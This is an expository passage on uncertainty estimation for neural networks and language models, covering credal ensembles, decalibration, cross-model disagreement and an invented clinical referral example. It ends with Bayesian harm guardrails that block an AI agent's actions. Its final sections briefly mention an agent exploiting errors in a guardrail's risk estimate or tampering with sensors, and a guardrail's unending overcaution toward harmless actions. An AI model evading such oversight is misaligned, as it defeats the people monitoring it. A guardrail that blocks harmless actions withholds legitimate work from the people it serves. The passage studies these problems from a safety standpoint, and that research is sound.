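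An ordinary ensemble of 20 networks, with intervals built in the same way, had a coverage of 0.450, an efficiency of 0.963 and an AUROC of 0.957 for SVHN. CreRL's best detection result was about as good, and it came at the threshold where CreRL most resembles an ordinary ensemble. CreRL's advantage is that it lets users control coverage, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't. On ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2 raised CreRL's coverage from 0.246 to 0.851 and reduced its efficiency from 0.757 to 0.312. The ordinary ensemble had a coverage of 0.453 and an efficiency of 0.607, which was about as good as CreRL's result at a similar coverage.

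Coverage also depends heavily on the method used to build a set from the networks' predictions. On CIFAR-10, the same ordinary ensemble covered 45% of the vote distributions when each class had its own interval, but none when the set contained only mixtures of the predictions.

CreRL still trains several networks separately and requires each to fit the data to a stated degree. It needs no training data once the networks are trained, and early stopping saves time. Ten networks took about 12,700 seconds to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 21,400 for an ordinary ensemble of ten. But CreRL doesn't search for disagreement at a particular input. Although the biased starting points make the networks differ in general, training doesn't push any of them towards "dog" for the lion. If all 20 rely on the features that make the lion look like a cat, the credal set will be narrow and wrong.

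### Shifting the outputs of a trained network

Decalibration, the method of Hofman and colleagues, needs only one trained network. It adds a constant $c_j$ to the raw score (logit) of each class $j$, which shifts the original probability of class $k$, $p_k(x)$, to

$$p_k(x; c) = \frac{p_k(x)\, e^{c_k}}{\sum_j p_j(x)\, e^{c_j}}.$$

A set of constants is plausible if the shifted network's likelihood on the training data is at least $\alpha$ times the original's. The goal is to find the highest and lowest values each probability can take under plausible constants.

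We can find the upper end exactly. The logarithm of a shifted probability is the class's score minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The score is linear in the constants and the other term is convex, so the difference is concave. The log-likelihood is a sum of such differences, one for each training example, so it is concave too, and the plausible constants form a convex set. A standard solver can therefore maximise the log-probability of class $k$ over that set, with a guarantee that no plausible constants give a higher value. QUAM's search can't provide such an outer bound, but this one covers only this very small class of models.

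The lower end is harder because minimising a concave function is generally not a convex problem and can have many local solutions. Hofman and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing one constant at a time. The plausible values of a single constant $t$ form an interval, and the probability of its class always rises with $t$, so the ends of this interval give the ends of the probability's range. Finding each end takes one small optimisation. CIFAR-10 needs 20 in total, and the resulting constants can be reused for every input.

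In the timing test, the methods that use ten networks took between about 12,700 and 29,800 seconds to train. Decalibration took 2,100 seconds, nearly all of it spent training the one network that any method needs.

#### Why a confident error stays confident

The price of this speed follows from the formula. If only one class's score changes, by $t$, and its original probability is $p$, the new probability is

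$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1 - p + p\,e^{t}}.$$

The input $x$ no longer appears, except through $p$. The shift multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^t$, and the limits on $e^t$ are the same for every input. Suppose that the training data allow $e^t$ to range from 1/2 to 2:

| Original probability | Lowest | Highest | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.129 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.015 |
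| 0.999 | 0.9980 | 0.9995 | 0.0015 |

For small shifts, the width is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the length of the interval for $t$. Decalibration therefore gives large epistemic uncertainty when $p$ is near 0.5 and almost none when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for both the lion and an ordinary cat, they get the same interval, from 0.980 to 0.995.

Loosening the budget doesn't fix this, because a range for $e^t$ wide enough to bring the lion's 0.99 down to 0.5 would do the same to every cat that the network labels with 99% confidence. Changing all the constants together doesn't help either, because the shifted probabilities still depend only on the original ones. Decalibration can therefore distinguish the lion from a cat only if the network's original outputs for them differ.

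#### What the tests show

The detection results fit this analysis. For detecting SVHN images with a CIFAR-10 network, Hofman and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.894 at $\alpha = 1$, against 0.957 for an ordinary ensemble of 20. In theory, $\alpha = 1$ should give every input a single point and a score of zero. Intervals can still appear if the trained network's constants are not quite optimal for the training data, or if the solver is imprecise. These intervals should be very narrow, so the score is close to a measure of how uncertain the network's original prediction is. The entropy of that prediction would be the natural comparison and takes no extra work, but the detection tables don't include it.

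As the budget grew, detection got worse and then reversed. The AUROC was 0.744 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.303 at $\alpha = 0.4$, so at the lower threshold the familiar images usually had the higher scores. By then, nearly every set probably contained a nearly uniform distribution, so the highest entropy was about the same for all images. The ranking would then depend on the lowest entropy, which is smallest for the images the network is most confident about.

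Deep deterministic uncertainty, which measures how unusual an input's features inside the network are compared with those of the training images, did better on SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.973. It can give the lion and the cat different scores even if the network's outputs for them are identical. On clothing pictures, however, it did worse than decalibration (0.892 against 0.933). Hofman and colleagues also point out that it measures how familiar an input is, which doesn't directly show how far to trust the predicted probabilities.

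Decalibration is mainly useful for large pre-trained models, which only a few companies can retrain many times. Hofman and colleagues tested it on one such model, CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP's original training data are unavailable, so they measured the likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training images instead. The budget is therefore based on how well the model fits CIFAR-10 rather than the data it learned from.

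Some of the examples look reassuring. When CLIP mislabelled a ship in a dry dock, its intervals for "ship", "truck" and "automobile" were all wide. When the descriptions were in Swahili, CLIP's accuracy fell from 89% to 9%, and for the one picture shown in several languages, its intervals became wide for every class. In the most worrying example, BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images, misclassified a melanoma with high confidence, and decalibration reported low uncertainty. Ordinary CLIP, though less accurate on these skin images overall, classified the same melanoma correctly with more uncertainty. These pictures were selected, but the formula implies that decalibration will report low uncertainty for every confident mistake.

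TabPFN is a model for tabular data that reads the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Hofman and colleagues used decalibration to choose which rows to label next, and the model improved faster than with randomly chosen rows on the tables they show. However, random choice is a weak comparison. With two classes and small shifts, the rows with the widest intervals are those whose original probability is closest to 50%, and choosing those rows is a standard strategy that needs no decalibration.

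On CIFAR-10, Decalibration had better combinations of coverage and efficiency than CreRL when coverage was high. This is consistent with its failure on confident errors, because coverage is an average over ordinary test images, most of which the network gets right. Coverage can be high even if the set is wrong for nearly all of the rare confident mistakes.

### Comparing language models from different developers

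Training even one alternative to a large language model is usually too expensive, but other organisations have already trained some. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether these models can help catch wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. A common check is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree, but this misses such mistakes because the wrong answers agree too.

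Their measure needs only the text of the answers. Let $s$ be the similarity in meaning between two answers, with 1 for the same meaning. A second, smaller model computes it from numerical representations of the two texts. For a reference model, the scores are:

- **Self-disagreement:** one minus the average similarity between the reference model's own answers.
- **Total uncertainty:** one minus the average similarity between the reference model's answers and those of the other models.
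- **Epistemic uncertainty:** the total minus the self-disagreement.

This has the same structure as question (b), with total uncertainty in place of the cross-entropy and self-disagreement in place of the entropy. Suppose the reference model always answers A. Of four other models, two always answer A, one always answers B and one always answers C. If different answers have zero similarity, the self-disagreement is 0 and the epistemic term is 0.5.

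Unlike a KL divergence, the epistemic term can be negative. If the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, and all the others always give A, the self-disagreement is 0.48 and the total is 0.40, so the epistemic term is −0.08.

Hamidieh and colleagues used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model took a turn as the reference on ten tasks, with 100 prompts per task. To keep the comparison fair, they computed self-disagreement from ten answers by one model and total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five. A larger language model judged which answers were correct. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above correct ones, averaged over the five reference models.

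| Task | Self-disagreement | Epistemic term alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

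The total did better on average on every task. Disagreement between models was often poor at detecting wrong answers on its own, but it helped where self-disagreement was uninformative. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than the correct ones. Asking one model more often didn't have the same effect. For Mistral on TriviaQA, going from 5 to 20 answers raised the AUROC of self-disagreement only from 0.71 to 0.76, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.87.

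The method also worked on models whose weights are not public. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and 0.58 is still close to the 0.5 that guessing would give.

The AUROCs are given to three decimal places but are less precise than that. With 100 questions, the AUROC for one model has a standard error of about 0.05 even if half the answers are wrong. On CoQA and the translation task, the models were right at least 91% of the time, so each AUROC there depends on three to nine wrong answers. Hamidieh and colleagues report the comparison for Mistral on TriviaQA in two tables with the same numbers of answers, but the total improves the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.815 in one and from 0.74 to 0.85 in the other. The total improves the AUROC for most models and tasks, and that consistency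 is better evidence than the size of any single gain.

On one GPU, the five models took 392 seconds for the TriviaQA questions, while a single model giving the same number of answers took 244 seconds. The five models took longer because the program had to load each one in turn. With a GPU for each model, they took about 78 seconds.

#### Weak critics and shared errors

These language models don't have to fit the reference model's training data, as an adversarial model does. They are chosen for their similar size and benchmark scores, and the average gives them equal weight. They may disagree with the reference model simply because they are worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, and adding the other models' answers lowered its AUROC there from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the less reliable models cause such losses. Even so, on TriviaQA the total beat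 self-disagreement when the reference model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, several times the size of the models it was compared with.

Models can also disagree without either being wrong, since two good summaries of one article may have little in common. The epistemic term worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. In those tasks the correct answers resemble one another, while the wrong ones usually differ.

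The more dangerous case is when the models all give the same wrong answer. Suppose that all five developers trained on web pages that repeat the same false date for an event, and that all five models give this date every time. Self-disagreement, epistemic uncertainty and total uncertainty are then all zero, even though the answer is wrong. The ensemble whose members all read the digit and ignored the photograph failed in the same way. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data or architectures can make the method underestimate epistemic uncertainty. They made this more likely by deliberately choosing models of the same general design that probably learned from overlapping data.

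The results on TruthfulQA may be an example. Its questions target misconceptions common in human writing, and the total improved the AUROC by only 0.024. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of acceptable answers, but models that had all learned the same misconception would produce the same result. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, which would require counting how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

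Using models from different developers seems to help. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other models with copies of the reference model with random noise added to their weights, the improvement was smaller overall. Independent training removes some shared errors, but not those that come from shared data.

### Searching over answers instead of weights

The group behind QUAM also applied its idea of a targeted search to language models. The resulting method, SDLG, leaves the weights fixed and searches for different answers that the same model might have given (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024, *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*).

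A model can spread its probability over several phrasings of one fact without being uncertain about the fact, so Aichberger and colleagues group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if a separate language model, trained to detect entailment, classifies each as following from the other. *Semantic entropy*, a measure from earlier work, is the entropy of the probability distribution over these groups.

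The usual way to estimate it is to sample perhaps ten answers at random, which can easily miss an improbable one. SDLG looks for such answers deliberately:

1. Generate a first answer.
2. Give this answer to the entailment model as both of its inputs, and use gradients to find which changes to the words would turn "follows from" into "contradicts".
3. Score every possible replacement of one token by another. The score is the average of three numbers: how much the answer's meaning depends on the original token, how directly the replacement would change that meaning, and how probable the language model considers the replacement.
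4. Make the replacement with the highest score, discard everything after it, and let the language model finish the sentence.
5. Return to the first answer and repeat with the next-best replacement.

In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", the search favours replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" over replacing "proposed" with "introduced", provided the model gives "Schweitzer" a reasonable probability. Only the first replacement changes the meaning in an important way.

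Because the search forces a token that the model would rarely generate, counting the new answer like any other would exaggerate the uncertainty. SDLG corrects for this with importance sampling. Under some simplifying assumptions, the correct weight for an answer is the probability that the model assigned to the forced token, so if that probability was 2%, the answer gets a weight of 0.02. QUAM's score lacks such a correction, which is much easier to make in SDLG because a language model outputs the probability of each token.

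The experiments used OPT, a family of language models from 2022, and measured how well the semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above correct ones. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters and ten answers per question:

| Method | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, earlier estimator | 0.438 | 0.745 | 0.817 |
| Random sampling, corrected estimator | 0.864 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
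| SDLG, corrected estimator | 0.927 | 0.768 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement over the earlier method comes from a better formula for the entropy, not the search. The formula estimates the probability of each group of answers, then computes the entropy from those probabilities. The search made a clear difference only on TruthfulQA, where answers are whole sentences.

On CoQA, SDLG produced 74% more distinct meanings than random sampling after ten answers, but the AUROC barely changed, so finding more alternatives does not guarantee a better uncertainty score. Because SDLG reuses the part of the answer before the replaced token, it needed at least 15% to 33% fewer operations than random sampling, depending on the dataset.

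SDLG needs no training data and no second language model of comparable size, only the small entailment model and the token probabilities. But it measures only aleatoric uncertainty, as Aichberger and colleagues state, and they leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. All the alternatives come from one set of weights, so the search can only find uncertainty already present in that model's output probabilities. If a model gives a false answer with a probability of 99.9% and one alternative has the rest, even a perfect search would give a semantic entropy of only 0.008.

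## Checking a confident prediction before acting on it

The case for using adversarial models as a safety check has four steps:

1. The reference model makes a confident prediction.
2. Another model fits the training data about as well and contradicts it.
3. So the training data do not justify the confidence.
4. So the system should abstain or ask a person.

Schweighofer and colleagues compare this to a trial. If the defence presents an account as plausible as the prosecutor's, the judges become uncertain and rule for the defendant. The comparison supports the first three steps better than the last. Courts acquit when in doubt because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. Whether a classifier should abstain when in doubt also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which somebody has to estimate.

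### Objections to the four steps

The first step treats 99% confidence as possibly unsupported, even if the model is calibrated. Calibration means that 99% of all predictions made with that confidence are right, and finding another model doesn't change that. But these predictions may be right 85% of the time for a few inputs and 99.7% of the time for most others. The check is useful if it can tell these inputs apart.

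The second step depends on the slack, because a flexible network can fit its training data and still give almost any answer for one new input. Comparing inputs under the same search settings partly avoids this problem. For a practical decision, one can also choose the cutoff using held-out cases with known outcomes. The slack then needs no theoretical justification, because those cases show how often predictions with a given loss of fit are wrong.

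The objection to the third step is that data never justify a prediction by themselves. The rule "the sun rises every day until tomorrow" fits the past as well as the ordinary rule does, yet it doesn't make anyone less confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. Every inference from data relies on a prior that favours some rules over others, and held-out tests can provide evidence for that prior. If a network's preference for certain features has worked on thousands of held-out pictures of cats and dogs, that is a good reason to trust it on another cat but a poor reason to trust it on a lion. The third step therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the confidence depends on assumptions the training data don't test, and the prediction may still be right.

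Abstaining at the fourth step has drawbacks, and the person who takes over may do worse than the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a system's inaccurate predictions when making treatment decisions and 134 to a system that withheld them. Treatment accuracy was 55% with the predictions and 62% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Withholding them increased false negatives, though only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before. Abstaining alone may therefore be a poor safeguard where a false negative is the more harmful mistake. It would be safer for an abstention to trigger a specific action, such as a biopsy or a second reader.

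### A referral decision from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A clinic classifies photographs of moles with a network trained on 20,000 labelled pictures. For one patient's mole, the network gives "benign" a probability of 99%. The clinic then searches for the network that best fits the training data while giving "malignant" a probability of at least 50% for the same mole. The best one found has a total log-likelihood on the training data 3.2 lower than the original network's, so its mean loss is 0.00016 higher.

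A single training picture could account for the whole drop if the probability of its correct label fell from 99% to 4%, so it helps to check which pictures the alternative model fits worse. If most of the drop comes from a picture of a benign mole that looks just like the patient's, the alternative fits the most relevant training example poorly, and its disagreement is weaker evidence against the original prediction.

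The alternative falls outside the usual 95% cutoff, which is a drop of 1.92. But that cutoff doesn't reflect the harm of missing a melanoma. To set its own cutoff, the clinic runs the same search on 10,000 held-out moles that the network also labelled "benign" with about 99% confidence, and whose diagnoses were confirmed by biopsy. As expected of a calibrated network, 100 of them were malignant.

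| Loss of fit when forced to "malignant" | Moles | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 2 to 5 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 5 to 10 | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 10 to 20 | 2,400 | 15 | 0.6% |
| Above 20 | 6,000 | 20 | 0.3% |

Suppose that a missed melanoma is 50 times as bad as a referral, and that a referral always leads to the right diagnosis. If the chance of malignancy is $p$, not referring is on average $50p$ times as bad as referring, so referral is worthwhile if $p$ exceeds 1/50, or 2%. The patient's loss of fit of 3.2 puts her in the 5% band, so the clinic refers her.

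This is a version of *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Let $c$ be the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The rule is to answer only if the probability of the best label exceeds $1 - c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where any probability above 80% is enough. In the clinic, $c$ is 0.02, so the threshold is 98%, and the network's own 99% would be enough to send the patient home. The loss of fit changes the decision because it replaces an average over 10,000 moles with an estimate for moles more like hers.

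Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that the costs are usually unknown too. The held-out cases help estimate the probabilities. With 20 malignant moles out of 400, a 95% confidence interval for the patient's band runs from about 3% to 8%, entirely above the 2% threshold. The costs remain a judgement and can differ between patients. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rule's cost of abstaining vary by input, which would suit a clinic where some patients live hours from the nearest specialist.

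The total cost for the 10,000 moles shows what different cutoffs achieve:

| Rule | Referrals | Melanomas missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Refer below 2 | 200 | 70 | 3,700 |
| Refer below 5 | 600 | 50 | 3,100 |
| Refer below 10 | 1,600 | 35 | 3,350 |
| Refer everybody | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Of these cutoffs, 5 results in the least overall harm. If a missed melanoma were only as bad as 10 referrals, the threshold would be 10%, and the clinic would refer only moles with a loss of fit below 2, so the patient would go home. If it were as bad as 100 referrals, the threshold would be 1% and the cutoff would rise to 10.

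### Why most alarms are false

Of the 600 referrals below the cutoff of 5, 550 are false alarms. This is hard to avoid when errors are rare. If a fraction $\pi$ of the confident predictions are wrong, and the check flags a fraction $s$ of the wrong ones and $f$ of the right ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 1%, $s$ is 50% and $f$ is 5.6%, which gives 8.3%. The check is still worthwhile, because finding one melanoma takes 12 referrals and missing one is as bad as making 50. But a doctor who sees eleven false alarms for every melanoma may stop taking the alarms seriously, and the calculation leaves this out.

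The cutoff also doesn't transfer to clinics where errors are more or less common. Suppose another clinic uses the same network, and only one in 1,000 of its confident "benign" predictions is wrong. If the loss of fit is distributed as before within both the malignant and benign groups, even the band below 2 contains only 1.7% malignant moles. This is under the 2% threshold, so the clinic shouldn't refer anybody based on this check. If one in ten of these predictions were wrong, even the band above 20 would contain 3.5% malignant moles, and the clinic should refer everybody.

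### Which confident errors the check can catch

The check can catch errors caused by gaps in the training data, such as errors on unfamiliar inputs. If the training set contains no moles under fingernails, for example, the data may do little to determine the weights that matter for a picture of one. A search can then find weights that change the picture's predicted label while fitting the training data almost as well.

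Another cause is that several features predict the labels equally well. Suppose every melanoma in the training pictures has an irregular border and also a ruler beside it, because doctors measured the suspicious moles. A network that relies on the ruler will confidently label a melanoma photographed without one "benign", even though another network that relies on the border fits the training data just as well and labels it "malignant". A good search can find this second network even if ordinary training never would.

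The check can't catch errors that all the fitting models share. If a laboratory mislabelled every melanoma of a rare type as benign, a model has to repeat the mistake to fit the data, and more wrong labels make the check more reassuring. Suppose the training set contains ten mislabelled pictures that are nearly identical to the patient's, and the network gives each a 99% chance of being benign. An alternative model that gives the patient's picture a 50% chance of being malignant must do the same for all ten, which lowers the log-likelihood by $10 \ln(0.99/0.5) = 6.8$. That exceeds the clinic's cutoff, so the clinic rules out the alternative and sends the patient home. Models can also share an error because none of them can represent the truth, like the straight lines that all gave nearly the same wrong value for a sine curve.

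In other cases, a model that makes a different prediction exists, but the search can't reach it. For example, a melanoma might differ from a harmless mole only in colour. If the network's earlier layers don't encode colour, changing only the last layer won't produce a model that tells the two apart. A search that also changes earlier layers can still miss such a model if it stops too early or gets stuck in a local optimum.

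Some errors are due to chance. When the true model gives "benign" a probability of 99%, that prediction is wrong 1% of the time, and searching over models cannot identify those cases.

A failed check is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. A failed check shows that a dissenting model exists, but a prediction may pass because the search missed such a model or because the whole model class is wrong. In the invented clinic, a failed check raises the chance of malignancy from 1% to 8.3%, while a passed one lowers it only to 0.5%. Half of the melanomas pass the check, and 92% of the predictions that fail it are correct, so neither result proves whether a prediction is right.

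The held-out cases show how often a prediction that passes the check is wrong, but only if their labels are reliable. If the clinic had taken these cases from the laboratory that mislabelled the training set, the missed melanomas would have counted as correct predictions.

### Inputs that somebody has manipulated

An attacker may also target the uncertainty estimate itself. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues study inputs altered to make the estimate misleading, whether or not the prediction is right, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. Lowering the estimate hides predictions that need review. Raising it makes doctors examine cases that the system could have handled. They found that attacks aimed only at the estimate distorted it more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong prediction.

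Ledda and colleagues also describe an earlier defence that used disagreement between dropout passes to detect altered images. It caught 96% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. A later attack got past this defence 98% of the time, though it had to change the images a lot.

These attacks target dropout, ensembles and measures of distance between features, rather than methods that run a separate search over models for each input. Such a search may be harder to fool, but that needs testing. The clinic's cutoff is based on unaltered photographs, so it is not evidence of how altered ones would score.

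### Bounding the probability of harm

The same reasoning applies to actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies *guardrails*, programs that block an AI agent's proposed action if the risk of harm is too high. It uses theories about how the world works instead of networks, and each theory gives a probability that the action causes harm.

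They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. Averaging their risk estimates amounts to a vote, which can give the wrong answer if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest estimate, which is the upper end of the prediction range, can't be lower than that member's, so it is a safe upper limit on the true risk.

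Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues first discard the implausible ones. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Take three theories about one action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Kept at α = 0.1? | Kept at α = 0.04? |
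|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% | yes | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 5% | yes | yes |
| C | 0.05 | 60% | no | yes |

The posterior average of the risk is about 5%. The most cautious theory in the set gives a risk of 5% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 60% at $\alpha = 0.04$. A guardrail that blocks the action when this second estimate exceeds 10% would allow it at $\alpha = 0.1$ and block it at $\alpha = 0.04$.

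Write $I^\alpha_t$ for the set of theories kept after $t$ observations $Z_{1:t}$, $\tau^*$ for the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ for its prior probability, and $H_t$ for whether harm occurs in the situation $x_t$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$P(H_t = 1 \mid x_t, \tau^*, Z_{1:t}) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha_t} P(H_t = 1 \mid x_t, \tau, Z_{1:t})$$

at all times and in all situations. The observations need not be independent, so the result covers an agent whose own actions affect what it observes.

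The proof shows that the true theory stays in the set. Whatever has been observed so far, one divided by the true theory's posterior is not expected to rise at the next step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this quantity ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the posterior of the true theory always stays above $\delta P(\tau^*)$, which is more than $\alpha$. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the set, because the combined posterior in the rule can't exceed 1.

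A simpler bound applies when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, C in the table. After enough data, this theory's risk estimate is at least the true risk, but the user can't determine from this result when there is enough.

#### If the true theory is missing

The bound requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only theories with a positive prior are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The evidence for one theory over the other then depends only on the lead of heads over tails, which drifts at random forever. A lead of 20, which is unremarkable after 10,000 tosses, gives the 60% theory a posterior of 99.97%.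 If tails is the harmful outcome and $\alpha$ is 0.01, only that theory remains in the set. The risk under that theory is 40%, which is below the true risk of 50%.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, argues that this assumption makes the guarantee circular for open-ended use. Confirming that the list contains the true theory would require showing that the system models the world well enough to predict harm, which is most of what the guarantee was meant to provide. The objection is weaker in a narrow setting where engineers know the possible mechanisms.

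#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. The agent knows each arm's features but has to infer the list from noisy rewards, and it favours arms with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about the average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms tend to be the most dangerous.

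The experiment covered 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show a clear practical advantage for using the most cautious theory.

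Those middling values may also be too high for the theorem to apply. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal priors, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only when $\alpha$ is below 0.00005, and no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. In practice, for larger $\alpha$, the estimates were at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this overall result came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

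Even a guardrail given the true risk of every action did badly with a lenient limit, because a limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. If it allows actions with a 10% risk of death, an agent that takes 25 of them has a 93% chance of dying.

#### Caution that never ends

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1%, and a rival with a prior of 0.01% makes the same predictions except that pressing a certain button causes a disaster. As long as nobody presses the button, no observation can change the relative probability of the two theories, so after the data have ruled out all the others, the rival has a posterior of about 1%.

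A 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$, so the rival stays in the set and the guardrail always blocks the button, even though the posterior average risk is only 1%. Raising $\alpha$ enough to exclude the rival gives up the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. In this example, one safe press by the mentor would eliminate the rival.

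Keeping unlikely theories can also help the guardrail block sensor tampering. Until somebody tampers with the sensors, the data can't distinguish the theory that harm depends on what actually happens from the theory that it depends on what the sensors record. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories probably stay in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt if tampering is harmful under the correct theory.

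Several practical problems remain. Finding the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, someone has to define "harm" as something a theory can predict, and an agent may learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

#### Work since 2024

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail called Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals. It would raise a warning if the probability of harm crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The second condition extends the principle of following the most cautious theory to interpretations of those goals. The paper suggests adapting existing language models to the task in the short term.

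*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal further with a guardrail that compares the predicted risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by at least a set amount. A given increase in probability adds more to the log-odds when the risk is near zero than when it is near 50%. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1.10, whereas raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A limit of 1 would therefore block the first answer and allow the second, although the second increases the probability of harm 50 times as much.

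The new guardrail also relies on a single estimate, trained to approximate the posterior average, instead of the most cautious plausible theory. This makes it less prone to overcaution, because it would give the button's disaster theory only its 1% posterior weight. But if the correct theory has a low posterior probability, the average can hide its prediction, which is the problem the committee example was meant to address.

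Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident where the true posterior is not. They assume that its answers converge to the posterior on the queries it will receive in use, and they acknowledge that rare queries can be exceptions. Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training produces a predictor whose errors combine across many answers to cause serious harm. It bounds the chance of this by the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that the share is small because serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of errors, which is rare among such predictors, and that the factor is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

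*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by LawZero, the nonprofit leading the work, says the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Confidently classifying a melanoma as benign is such a mistake, so the theorem does not remove the need to check individual predictions.

The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that a system that takes actions needs a safe default action. But a safe default may not exist. For example, if a self-driving car's classifier can't tell whether the object ahead on a motorway is a plastic bag or a rock, braking hard and driving on are both dangerous.
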